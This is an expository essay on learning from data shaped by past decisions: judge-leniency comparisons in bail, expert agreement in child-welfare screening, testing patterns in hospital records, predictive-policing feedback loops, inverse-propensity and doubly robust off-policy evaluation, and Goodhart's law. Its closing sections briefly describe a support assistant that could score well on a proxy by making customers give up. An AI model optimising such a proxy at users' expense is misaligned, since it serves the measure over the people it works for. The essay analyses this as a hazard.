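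The comparison assumes that the algorithm would also detain the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. If it would have released some of them, nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Rambachan and colleagues therefore describe the result as one point in the set of answers that the data allow.

They instead use differences between judges to calculate the whole set. With random assignment, the failure rate if everyone were released should be about the same in both caseloads. The lenient judge's cases put that rate between 18% (180 in 1,000) and 28% (280 in 1,000), and the strict judge's put it between 10.5% and 40.5%. Only values from 18% to 28% fit both. Adding the lenient judge's cases therefore narrows the range from 30 percentage points to 10 and shows that the 15% obtained by filling in was too low.

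The comparison works only if the judges are assigned similar cases. If the lenient judge hears mostly minor charges, his defendants can't stand in for the strict judge's. The release decision must also be the only way a judge affects whether defendants appear in court. If the lenient judge had court staff telephone every defendant the day before the hearing, the comparison would fail. Some other methods that use judge assignment require the strict judge to detain everyone the lenient one would detain, but this one doesn't. Rambachan and colleagues consider that assumption particularly unlikely to hold, since judges can disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how many people to detain.

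*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applied the approach to bail decisions in New York City and concluded that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime. These results came from simulations, and a real judge might overrule the algorithm. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if judges released more people than the most lenient judge did.

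### Cases on which experts agree

Comparing judges works only where they disagree. Sometimes they all detain the same kind of defendant, so there is no record of how such defendants behave when released. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

The usual statistical correction for an unrepresentative sample also fails in these cases. It weights each person by one divided by their probability of being in the sample, so a defendant who had a one-in-ten chance of release stands in for ten similar people. If the chance was zero, the sample contains no such defendants to weight. The correction therefore requires every kind of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome, a condition statisticians call positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels often violate positivity because skilled experts decide easy cases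 the same way every time.

One proposal is to use experts' agreement as information about unrecorded outcomes. The analyst first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which is an ordinary prediction task because every case has a decision. If a case's predicted chance of getting the decision that would reveal its outcome is below a threshold such as 5%, the analyst fills in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. The other cases keep their recorded outcomes, with weights if needed, and the analyst trains the final model on both groups.

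The researchers tried this on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Staff decide which to investigate. The county's data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014. For calls that staff investigated, the data showed whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years.

On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance. It had little to add, because staff screened out few calls predictably enough for the model to be confident about them. The researchers then altered the data, treating every call with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less as one that staff had correctly dismissed. A model trained only on the remaining calls performed very poorly over part of its range, and the researchers could detect this only by including the dismissed calls in the test. An ordinary test can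 therefore miss a serious failure, but the experiment is no evidence that real staff dismiss the right calls, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

Usually only one worker assesses each call, and one night-shift worker may take most calls of a certain kind, so apparent agreement among workers may be one person's habit. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each prediction of the experts' decision would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. It counts the experts as agreeing on a case only if the prediction doesn't depend mainly on one worker or a handful of workers.

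The researchers also use agreement among staff to correct the label. The hotline's task is to find children at risk, but the recorded outcome is removal from home, and a family may need a visit or other help without any reason to take the child away. Staff consistently treated some cases as high-risk when models trained on removals did not, and the researchers' method identified such cases with greater precision. The method improves predictions of risk if, in the cases where staff agree, their judgement is closer to the truth than the recorded outcome is.

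Call workers learn things from the caller that the model lacks. This private knowledge does limited damage here, because if what the caller says sways the decision, the decision can't be predicted almost perfectly from the file and the case never enters the agreed set. For the remaining cases, the method neither solves the problem of private knowledge nor makes it worse.

The main danger is that experts may agree because they share a prejudice or follow an exclusionary policy, which the method would then teach to the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis of past decisions can separate shared knowledge from shared error without further assumptions. The model doesn't learn a milder bias this way, such as staff investigating one group somewhat more often than another, because the decisions are not consistent enough to count as agreement. This protection seems limited,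 since the biases the model does learn are the ones that nobody in the office questioned.

### Putting a limit on hidden differences

An analyst may have no lenient judge to turn to and still find a failure rate of 40.5% absurd, since it requires every last detained defendant to skip court. Rambachan and colleagues let her say how much worse than the released defendants she thinks the detained ones could be. Let p be the failure rate among released defendants, r the share released, and δ the difference between the rate that detained defendants would have had and p. Then the rate under universal release is

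P(Y* = 1) = p + (1 − r) × δ

In the example this is 15% + 0.3δ. Setting δ to zero gives 15%, the same as simple filling-in, and varying it from −15 to +85 points gives the full range of 10.5% to 40.5%. If the analyst believes that detained defendants are riskier than released ones, but by no more than 20 points, the range is 15% to 21%. The full method sets separate limits for each kind of file, because judges may rely on private knowledge more in some cases than in others.

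Data can sometimes supply the limits. The lenient judge's cases put the overall rate between 18% and 28%. The people the strict judge detained would therefore have failed to appear between 25% and 58% of the time, so δ is between 10 and 43 points. A related outcome that exists for everyone can also help set the limits. A bank may be able to see whether an applicant it refused defaulted on some other credit product, and a hospital may see whether an untested patient later fell ill.

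Where no such data exist, the analyst can ask how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a county claims that fewer than 20% of defendants would fail to appear if it released everyone. The claim holds as long as δ is below 16.7 points (5/0.3), which means that fewer than about 32% of detained defendants would fail to appear if released. People who know the court can debate that figure more usefully than hidden differences in general.

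Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored hidden differences, an existing credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap between income groups to disappear (the "breakdown" level), and left readers to judge whether that level was plausible. When they built new scores, varying the assumed limits on hidden differences changed which applicants were rated low-risk or high-risk, enough to affect who would get a loan. The method shows how the results depend on these limits, but someone still has to choose them.

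Some questions can be answered without any limits. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider a regulator who asks whether an alternative algorithm would be at least as accurate for each of two groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. They call the set of algorithms that no alternative beats in this way the fairness-accuracy frontier. The question matters in American employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's interests.

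Inaccuracy here means the share of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong, and unfairness means the difference between two groups in the share of people who get each decision. Measuring unfairness this way doesn't require outcomes, so missing outcomes don't affect it. Accuracy can sometimes be judged despite missing outcomes too. If a judge released 90 of 100 defendants with similar files and 5 failed to appear, then between 5 and 15 of the 100 would have failed to appear had the judge released them all. An algorithm that labels all 100 as likely to fail is therefore wrong at least 85 times. If an algorithm makes such mistakes in both groups, its developers can correct them for the same share of each group, which improves accuracy for both without increasing unfairness.

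The paper gives a general test for whether an existing algorithm falls short of the frontier under every possible set of missing outcomes. If it does, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are. Locating the frontier exactly, though, requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random, and a judge's private knowledge undermines that assumption. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications to real data are still in preparation.

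### When the decision to test is informative

Earlier decisions leave gaps in a model's inputs as well as its labels. A hospital has a blood result only if somebody ordered the test. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the amount of data on a patient is a sign of how ill that patient is.

Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how strongly the amount of data in a patient's record is related to the patient's health. They needed a measure of health that didn't depend on how much was in the record, so they used the class that an anaesthetist assigns before an operation, after seeing the patient and consulting whatever sources are available. Class 1 is a healthy patient and class 4 is one whose disease is a constant threat to life. They left out the rarer classes 5 and 6, for dying and brain-dead patients. For 10,000 patients at a New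 York medical centre and two affiliated hospitals, they counted the days with laboratory results in the year before the anaesthetic.

Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on an average of 9.4 days, compared with 2.9 days for those in class 1. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with results as class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. About a quarter of all patients had no laboratory results. Everyone in the sample had received an anaesthetic, so the study provides little evidence about people who rarely go to hospital.

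Researchers often make the problem worse by trying to avoid missing data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are well and 100 are seriously ill, and a study includes only those with at least two results for a particular test. If 10% of the well patients and 60% of the ill ones qualify, the study has 90 well patients and 60 ill ones. The seriously ill then make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the hospital's patients. Although every record in the study is complete, a model trained on it would badly misrepresent the hospital's ordinary patients.

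The timing of a test carries information too. Hospitals collect most routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds, and a test at another hour often means that someone was alarmed. Using records from two Boston hospitals, Agniel, Kohane and Weber found in *Biases in Electronic Health Record Data Due to Processes within the Healthcare System* (2018) that, for most of the tests they could compare, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues also report, in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), that the hour of a test predicts mortality, in some cases better than its result.

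Kervezee and colleagues, who study the body's daily rhythms, also describe how this can mislead researchers. Blood sugar in critically ill patients appeared to rise and fall over 24 hours, and a study attributed this to biology. Later work found that staff sampled sicker patients more often, which accounted for at least part of the pattern. When analysts weighted each value by the time it covered, so that closely spaced tests each counted for less, the effect of the time of day shrank greatly.

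A cancer study from Munich suggests how much a modern model could predict from testing patterns alone. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the complication above one who doesn't; random guessing scores 0.5. The full model averaged 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned, without the results, reached 0.649.

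The researchers tried to keep testing habits out of the full model by using only 39 routine measurements, averaging repeat tests from the same day, and filling every gap with an estimate so that the data didn't indicate which tests a doctor had ordered. The data still included how many days had tests and how far apart those days were. When the researchers shuffled which measurement was which, without changing the overall intensity of testing, the score fell to 0.57. Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the values rather than on the ordering of tests. The drop is good evidence that the values matter, but it can't be used to work out how much of the 0.734 comes from testing patterns, because scrambled values may push predictions in the wrong direction as well as remove information.

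### What happens when testing habits change

A doctor's suspicion is legitimate evidence, and Lübberstedt and colleagues call the availability and timing of tests part of the signal. But the connection between tests and illness depends on staff, budgets and routines, which can change suddenly without any change in the biology.

Suppose doctors at a hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients, they test 100, and 30 of these have sepsis. Of the 900 they don't test, 9 have sepsis. A model that relies on the presence of the test learns a risk of 30% for tested patients and 1% for the rest. If the hospital then adds the test to its standard admission panel, all 1,000 patients get tested, and the model predicts 300 cases when there are 39. If a shortage instead means doctors can test only half of the patients they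 suspect have sepsis, the model assigns the other half the same 1% risk as other untested patients.

The same thing can happen when a model moves to a hospital with different routines. The Munich model did worse on an American intensive-care database, where its score for bacterial infections fell from 0.66 to 0.56. But Lübberstedt and colleagues attribute the weaker results largely to differences in how the two countries code diagnoses, which they could not separate from real differences between the patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which in outside evaluations missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They don't attribute the failure to testing habits, and it may have had other causes. Developers can at least check for the problem beforehand by training a model on counts and times alone, as the Munich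 team did. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, the full model may be relying on the hospital's routines rather than the patients' condition.

A model can also change the testing habits it relies on. If doctors skip the test because the model rates a patient as safe, the next model trains on records in which such patients have no test and no diagnosis, and it will rate them as safe more confidently.

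### Decisions that determine where the next data come from

Earlier decisions can create a feedback loop by determining what data is collected. If a bank refuses everyone without a credit history, it collects no repayment data that could lead its next model to accept them. Police officers record incidents in the places they patrol, and a program that predicts crime from those records sends them back to the same places.

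In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published predictive-policing algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the places it selected with estimates of drug use based on a national survey. The estimates spread drug use across most of the city, while the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to those neighbourhoods. When the researchers added the incidents that extra patrols might find there, its predictions favoured the same neighbourhoods more strongly. The study was a simulation and did not observe police using the software. The survey also has errors, because people may not admit to using drugs.

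*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the feedback mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded incident in one district, and each blue ball represents a recorded incident in another. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

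Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find an incident in either district, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones because of some past policy. On average, the police will spend 60% of their days in the red district and find 60% of their incidents there. The expected share of red balls stays at 60% however long they patrol, and each new batch of data appears to confirm it.

If the districts do differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose a patrol finds an incident on 20% of days in the red district and 10% in the blue, and the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. A fair record would be two-thirds red. On its average course, the urn is about 90% red by the time it holds 4,500 balls, and the red share keeps rising towards 100%. In the data, the blue district would eventually appear to have almost no crime, although it has half as much as the red one.

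Ensign and colleagues propose a correction in which the police draw a second ball after a patrol finds an incident, and record the incident only if the two colours differ. If the urn is 90% red, then over 100 days the police make on average 90 patrols in the red district, finding 18 incidents, and 10 in the blue district, finding 1. The chance that the second ball differs is 10% for a red incident and 90% for a blue one, so the police add on average 1.8 red balls and 0.9 blue ones. This is the correct ratio of two to one, and it does not depend on the urn's starting mix.

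The rule discards most of what the police find in the district they patrol most. An analyst who knows the propensities, here the probabilities that the police chose each district, can instead keep all the findings and divide each district's count by its propensity. This gives 18/0.9 = 20 and 1/0.1 = 10, again a ratio of two to one. Both methods need some patrols in each district. If the police stop visiting the blue district, positivity fails, as it does for defendants whom no judge releases, and no weighting can recover what the police would have found there.

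Calls from residents provide data that doesn't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports weakens the loop but doesn't remove it if incidents found by patrols still enter the data uncorrected. Their correction also assumes that officers treat the same behaviour alike in both districts. If officers search more people per patrol in the red district, they will find more incidents there for that reason alone, and dividing by the number of patrols won't reveal it.

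## What must a log contain to judge a decision rule that was never used?

Dividing by the propensity works for any system that picks among options partly at random, whether it sends out patrols, places advertisements or answers customers. Such a system can log only what followed the action it took. A developer with a new decision rule, or policy, would like to know how it would have done on last month's customers before trying it on next month's. Off-policy evaluation can estimate this from the log, but only if the log has the right fields.

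### The record of a decision

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chose which stories to show at the top of the MSN homepage. For each decision it recorded the context, the action, the outcome and the probability of that action. The options on offer belong in the record too, since yesterday's stories may not be available today. For an online shop's support assistant, the fields would be:

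- the context as it stood when the assistant replied, such as the customer's message and order history
- the replies it could have given
- the reply it gave
- the propensity, or the probability with which it chose that reply
- the outcome, and how long the shop waited for it

The software has to record the context, action and propensity at the moment of decision. Agarwal and colleagues had seen systems store only a reference to a user's profile, and another program then updated the profile before anyone trained on it. To measure the damage from such faults, they corrupted part of a day's MSN data, trained a rule on that part, and compared the rule's estimated performance on it with its performance on the clean remainder. With correct data, the two figures were within 5% of each other. When the researchers reset the browsing history in a fifth of the records, the figures differed by a factor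 of 1.2. The factor was 3.0 when they replaced the action in a tenth of the records but kept the original propensity, as happens when an editor overrules the system and the log stores the editor's choice. It was 8.7 when they included the chosen action among the model's inputs.

Outcomes must be logged carefully because they arrive after the decision, often through different software. If the system learns from each click as soon as it comes in, stories that attract quick clicks look better than they are. The Decision Service therefore waited the same amount of time for every story, ten minutes at MSN, and recorded a zero if no click had arrived by then. The shop could do the same, but with a ten-day window it would count a refund that arrives on the eleventh day as a failure.

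### The inverse-propensity estimator

Suppose the assistant can answer a refund question with a link to the help page or a step-by-step guide. Of 1,000 customers, 500 are regulars, who get the guide with probability 0.8, and 500 are new, who get it with probability 0.2. The guide works for 30% of the regulars and 10% of the new customers. On average, the log will record 120 successes among the 400 regulars who got the guide and 10 among the 100 new customers who got it, a success rate of 26%. Giving everyone the guide would solve only 20% of the problems, because regulars make up half of all customers but four in five of those who got the guide.

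The correction is to divide each success by the propensity of the action that led to it. A regular had a 0.8 chance of getting the guide, so each regular's success counts as 1.25 successes. A new customer's success counts as 5. The estimate is

(120/0.8 + 10/0.2) / 1,000 = 20%

This is the true rate, the average of 30% and 10%.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the general version. Let xₖ be the context of the k-th of n logged decisions, aₖ the action and rₖ the outcome. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the old rule chose action a in context x, and ν(a | x) the probability under the new rule. The new rule's estimated average outcome is

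V̂ = (1/n) Σₖ [ν(aₖ | xₖ) / μ(aₖ | xₖ)] × rₖ

For the rule "always send the guide", ν is 1 for the guide and 0 for the link, so the customers who got the link have zero weight.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions. To see why, take a single context x. The old rule picks each action a with probability μ(a | x), so the average weighted outcome is

Σₐ μ(a | x) × [ν(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × E[r | x, a] = Σₐ ν(a | x) × E[r | x, a]

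The two μs cancel, which leaves the average outcome under the new rule. Averaging over all contexts gives the new rule's overall result.

The derivation assumes outcomes are missing at random given the recorded context. This assumption fails when a bail judge acts on private knowledge, but it holds by design when a computer chooses at random and logs the probabilities.

The cancellation also requires positivity, which means μ can't be zero for any action the new rule might take. If new customers never get the guide, the formula gives 150/1,000, or 15%, because it counts all of them as failures. From the log alone, the true figure could be anything from 15% to 65%. Assuming that new customers respond like regulars would give 30%, which is even further from the truth, and an analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the log.

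Occasionally a log covers the alternatives without randomness. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes for an unresponsive machine to recover before moving its work elsewhere. Because it always waited that long, its log showed what would have happened with shorter waits. Agarwal and colleagues used the log to estimate that a better rule would cut wasted time by 19%. Once the new rule starts moving work early, the log no longer shows whether the machines it gave up on would have recovered.

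### When the propensity is small

An unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be useful. If new customers get the guide with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, about five of the 500 receive it, and each success among them adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. In about 61% of months, none of them succeeds and the estimate is around 15%. In about 30%, one succeeds and the estimate is around 25%. The estimates still average 20% over many months, but hardly any single month's estimate is close to that.

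One remedy is clipping, which limits the weights. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues drop every record whose weight exceeds a chosen maximum, then calculate how much the dropped records could change the estimate. With a maximum of 50, the shop would drop the new customers, whose weight is 100, and report a range of about 15% to 65%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the dropped records, so more months of the same data won't help, and the shop has to show new customers the guide more often. Collecting more of the same data would be enough if most of the uncertainty were ordinary sampling error.

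The doubly robust estimator combines weighting with prediction. An analyst first fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action. Relying on the predictions alone is risky, because the model learned mostly from cases that the old rule favoured. Dudík and colleagues start from the prediction and correct it wherever the log has a real outcome:

V̂ = (1/n) Σₖ { r̂(xₖ, ν) + [ν(aₖ | xₖ) / μ(aₖ | xₖ)] × (rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ)) }

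Here r̂(x, ν) is the predicted outcome averaged over the new rule's actions. Suppose the propensity is again 0.2, and the model is right about regulars but predicts that the guide works for 8% of new customers instead of 10%. The predictions alone give (150 + 40)/1,000, or 19%. The guide worked for 10 of the 100 new customers who got it, but the model predicted 8. Dividing the difference of 2 by 0.2 adds 10 successes, which raises the estimate to 20%. If the model had been right and the propensities wrong, the correction would have averaged zero, and the estimate would still have been 20%. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right.

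The reduction in the estimate's variance depends on how predictable the outcomes are. At a propensity of 0.01, even a perfect model removes only about 10% of the variance, because it can't predict which one in ten new customers will succeed. If the guide worked for 90% of them, a perfect model would remove about 90% of the variance.

### Advertisements on Bing

Bottou and colleagues tested weighting on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, more than a decade ago. They first showed that its ordinary logs could lead to wrong conclusions. On pages where the system expected the top ad to do well, users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% on other pages, so a popular top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But when the researchers split the pages by how well the system expected the second ad to do, the relation reversed in both groups. Where the top ad was expected to do well,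 users clicked on the second ad less often, at 4.8% against 5.1% in the group with weaker second ads and 15.6% against 18.1% in the group with stronger ones. The likely explanation is that people who search intending to buy click on more ads in every position. Another factor that nobody had recorded could have reversed the result again.

The researchers therefore added randomness. An ad appears above the search results only if its score clears a minimum, called the reserve. For five weeks the engine multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers used 22 million result pages to estimate what would have happened if the reserves had been higher or lower throughout. They also lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate share of the traffic, and the ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the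 estimates. The estimates became much more uncertain outside the range that the random numbers covered.

Researchers can use the same log to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it was collected, such as what would happen if the reserves varied with the search query. But the estimates leave out any reaction by advertisers, who might change their bids if the reserves fell permanently. The estimates also go out of date. A rule that Agarwal and colleagues trained on one day of MSN data achieved 73% of the click rate of a freshly trained rule the next day and 46% the day after.

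Outside researchers can rarely check an estimate of a decision rule's performance against a live result. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released logs from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had run several rules. Researchers can use one rule's log to estimate how another would perform, then compare the estimate with the second rule's actual results.

### Position bias

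Clicks are also hard to interpret, because a user who didn't click on an item may never have looked at it. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) describe two biases in search data from sites such as eBay. Users can click only on what the site shows them (presentation bias), and they click more on items near the top (position bias).

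Suppose 80% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth, and the two results get 8 and 4 clicks per 100 searches. Dividing each click count by the share of users who looked gives 10 and 20 clicks per 100 views, so users who saw the fifth result were twice as likely to click on it as those who saw the first. A model trained on the raw clicks would keep the weaker result on top, where it would keep getting more clicks.

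The site's software doesn't control where people look, so it can't log the probability that someone looked at an item. Developers have to estimate it, for example by showing the same item in different positions and comparing the clicks. In an offline evaluation at eBay, rather than a live test, models trained with this correction did better than an uncorrected one. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) reports that its weighting method still worked when the estimated probabilities were somewhat wrong.

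### Replies that no one else will ever get

Technology companies still don't routinely log propensities. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that computing them takes a lot of processing when a catalogue is large, and that many systems draw an item without calculating its probability. The problem is more extreme for language models. They build a reply from small pieces of text called tokens, and many can output the probability of each one. But a reply of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and dividing by a number that small gives no usable result.

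Athey and colleagues propose logging a second reply that the system could have given but didn't, along with the relative probability of the two. Suppose a developer wants to know whether friendlier replies keep users engaged. Homework questions and relationship questions get different kinds of reply, so comparing all friendly replies with all curt ones would confuse the effect of tone with the effect of topic. But within a pair of replies to the same question, only chance decided which one the user saw, so the developer can compare outcomes across pairs that contain one friendly and one curt reply, weighting by the logged relative probabilities. This requires a second call to the model for each sampled conversation. The result is the effect of friendly replies as this system writes them, including anything that tends to accompany friendliness, such as greater length.

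When users pick the model themselves, as they often do, there is no known propensity to log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and rate it highly. They argue that no amount of such data can establish which model would do best for everyone. Their alternative combines a small experiment, which assigns models at random, with replays of each model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how users rate a given output for a given prompt, and the replays show which outputs each model would produce. For the replays, the log has to contain everything that went into the model, including any documents it retrieved. The proof covers single replies but not longer conversations, in which a user's later messages can depend on things the log doesn't contain. The large usage log can still make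 the estimates more precise, but none of the methods Jin and Syrgkanis tried was best in every test.

Some services automatically choose which language model answers each query. They get a result only from the chosen model, but developers usually have test scores for all the models. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses these scores to reduce the number of live trials.

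### The cost of trying things at random

Random choice means some people get options the system expects to be worse. At Bing, it put slightly more ads above the search results, and the researchers found no significant change in clicks or revenue. MSN's system picked its top story at random a third of the time, yet in a two-week test on one part of the page it drew over 25% more clicks than the editors' ordering. Halving an already small propensity halves the number of people who get the option but roughly doubles the variance of the estimate.

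Developers can evaluate a new rule with fewer logged decisions if they choose propensities well. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 items and a new rule that recommends one of the ten best. A log of 1,000 decisions, concentrated on ten items that looked promising, gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 decisions spread evenly over the whole catalogue. This result depends on guessing well what the new rule will recommend, because the concentrated log contains nothing about the other 9,990 items. If designers know neither the new rule nor how users will respond, Douglas and colleagues show that spreading the decisions evenly minimizes the worst-case error.

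An A/B test, which splits customers at random between an old rule and a new one, can also need fewer customers if developers work out what both rules would have chosen each time. Jeunen (2026) argues in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that when both rules would show a customer the same thing, her response adds noise but no information about the difference between them. If the rules agree for 90% of customers, and responses vary equally whether or not the rules agree, giving those customers no weight reduces the number needed by about 90%. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations. The argument also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next, but a customer whom the new rule annoyed last week may respond differently today. Working out both choices is practical at least for search. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb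 Search Ranking* (2025) describes a system that generates both rankings for every search.

These savings don't make random choice acceptable where a bad option does serious harm. A shop can reasonably randomise between two wordings of a correct answer, but it shouldn't refuse one customer in a hundred a refund she is owed to see how she reacts. Dudík and colleagues note that, for ethical reasons, researchers who study treatment rules in medicine often work from past records instead of experimenting on patients. These researchers then have to estimate the propensities and hope the records include what the doctors knew. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risks of exploration to those of releasing an untested system, and cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, during a test drive in 2018. Developers can limit the random draw to options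 they would be willing to give anyone, but they can then use the log to evaluate only rules that stay within those options.

### An accurate estimate of the wrong outcome

One group that worked with the Decision Service wanted to answer technical-support questions automatically, and it penalised the system whenever a customer asked for a human. With complete logging, such a group could estimate without bias how often customers would ask for a human under a new rule, but a rule that made customers give up sooner would score well.

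At MSN, where the system learned from clicks, the team also tracked how often readers visited and how long they stayed. Both held steady or improved as clicks rose, which was somewhat reassuring because clicks alone are a poor measure of value. To make a similar check, the shop would have to match its assistant's conversations with refunds in its payments system.

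## What happens when a system optimises only what is measured?

Once a shop can estimate how often each version of its support assistant would end a conversation as "resolved", the obvious next step is to install the version with the highest figure. Optimising means searching in this way for whatever scores best on a measure. Comparing ten versions is mild optimisation, while training a model through many small adjustments is much stronger. The "resolved" count might track refunds quite well across ordinary versions of the assistant but still be a poor guide to refunds for the version that scores highest.

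Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first. Campbell was more concerned with how people behave. He argued that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

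### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

- Regressional: the measure is imperfect, so choosing by it also selects for its errors. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets tall players but probably not the best ones.
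- Extremal: very high scores lie outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows. An engineer who has learned from ordinary days how readings relate to damage would then underestimate the damage in a storm.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing the goal, or changes the conditions that connected them. A teacher who raises her pupils' marks has not taught them anything. A company that builds many windmills where a model correctly predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to make the prediction wrong.
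- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The remedies differ too. The coach can consider athleticism, skill and experience as well as height. Manheim suggests countering gaming by keeping a measure secret, choosing it at random or deciding on it only afterwards. The shop could tell its assistant's supplier that it will check one of several outcomes at the end of each month, without saying which. However, people who don't know how they will be judged may find the system unfair and stop trusting it.

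The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes this grouping, arguing that the “adversarial” category is too broad to be very useful and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about the regressional mechanism. The arithmetic gives the second objection some support.

Let G be an option's true value and ξ the error in measuring it, so that the option's score is M = G + ξ. Suppose G and ξ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of an option that scores m is then

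E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = m/2

An option that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. Value and error have the same distribution here, so on average each accounts for half of the score. If a developer measured the same option again, with a fresh error, the new score would also average 1.5.

A developer who keeps the top 1% of options by score gets an average true value of 1.88, while the top 1% by true value would average 2.67. Manheim and Garrabrant regard a loss of this kind as unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. Stricter selection still helps, since keeping only the top 0.1% by score raises the average true value to 2.38. The scores exaggerate the improvement, but anyone who knows the size of the errors can use the formula to correct for that. *Embedded Agency* therefore treats this as the easiest form of the problem.

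### When harder selection backfires

This reassuring result depends on the bell curve. The tail of each distribution matters, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Very large errors almost never happen under a bell curve, but under a power law they are uncommon and still occur, as very large fortunes do.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how the outcome of selection depends on these tails. To illustrate this with an invented example, let the true values of the options be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 0.1. The power-law errors are never smaller than 0.1, and their probability density falls with the fourth power of their size. The table gives the expected true value of an option at three scores.

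| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

With normal errors, a higher score always predicts a better outcome, although a score of 5 would practically never occur. With exponential errors, increases in the score above 1 make no difference. With power-law errors, a developer would do much better to install an option that scored 1.1 than one that scored 5.

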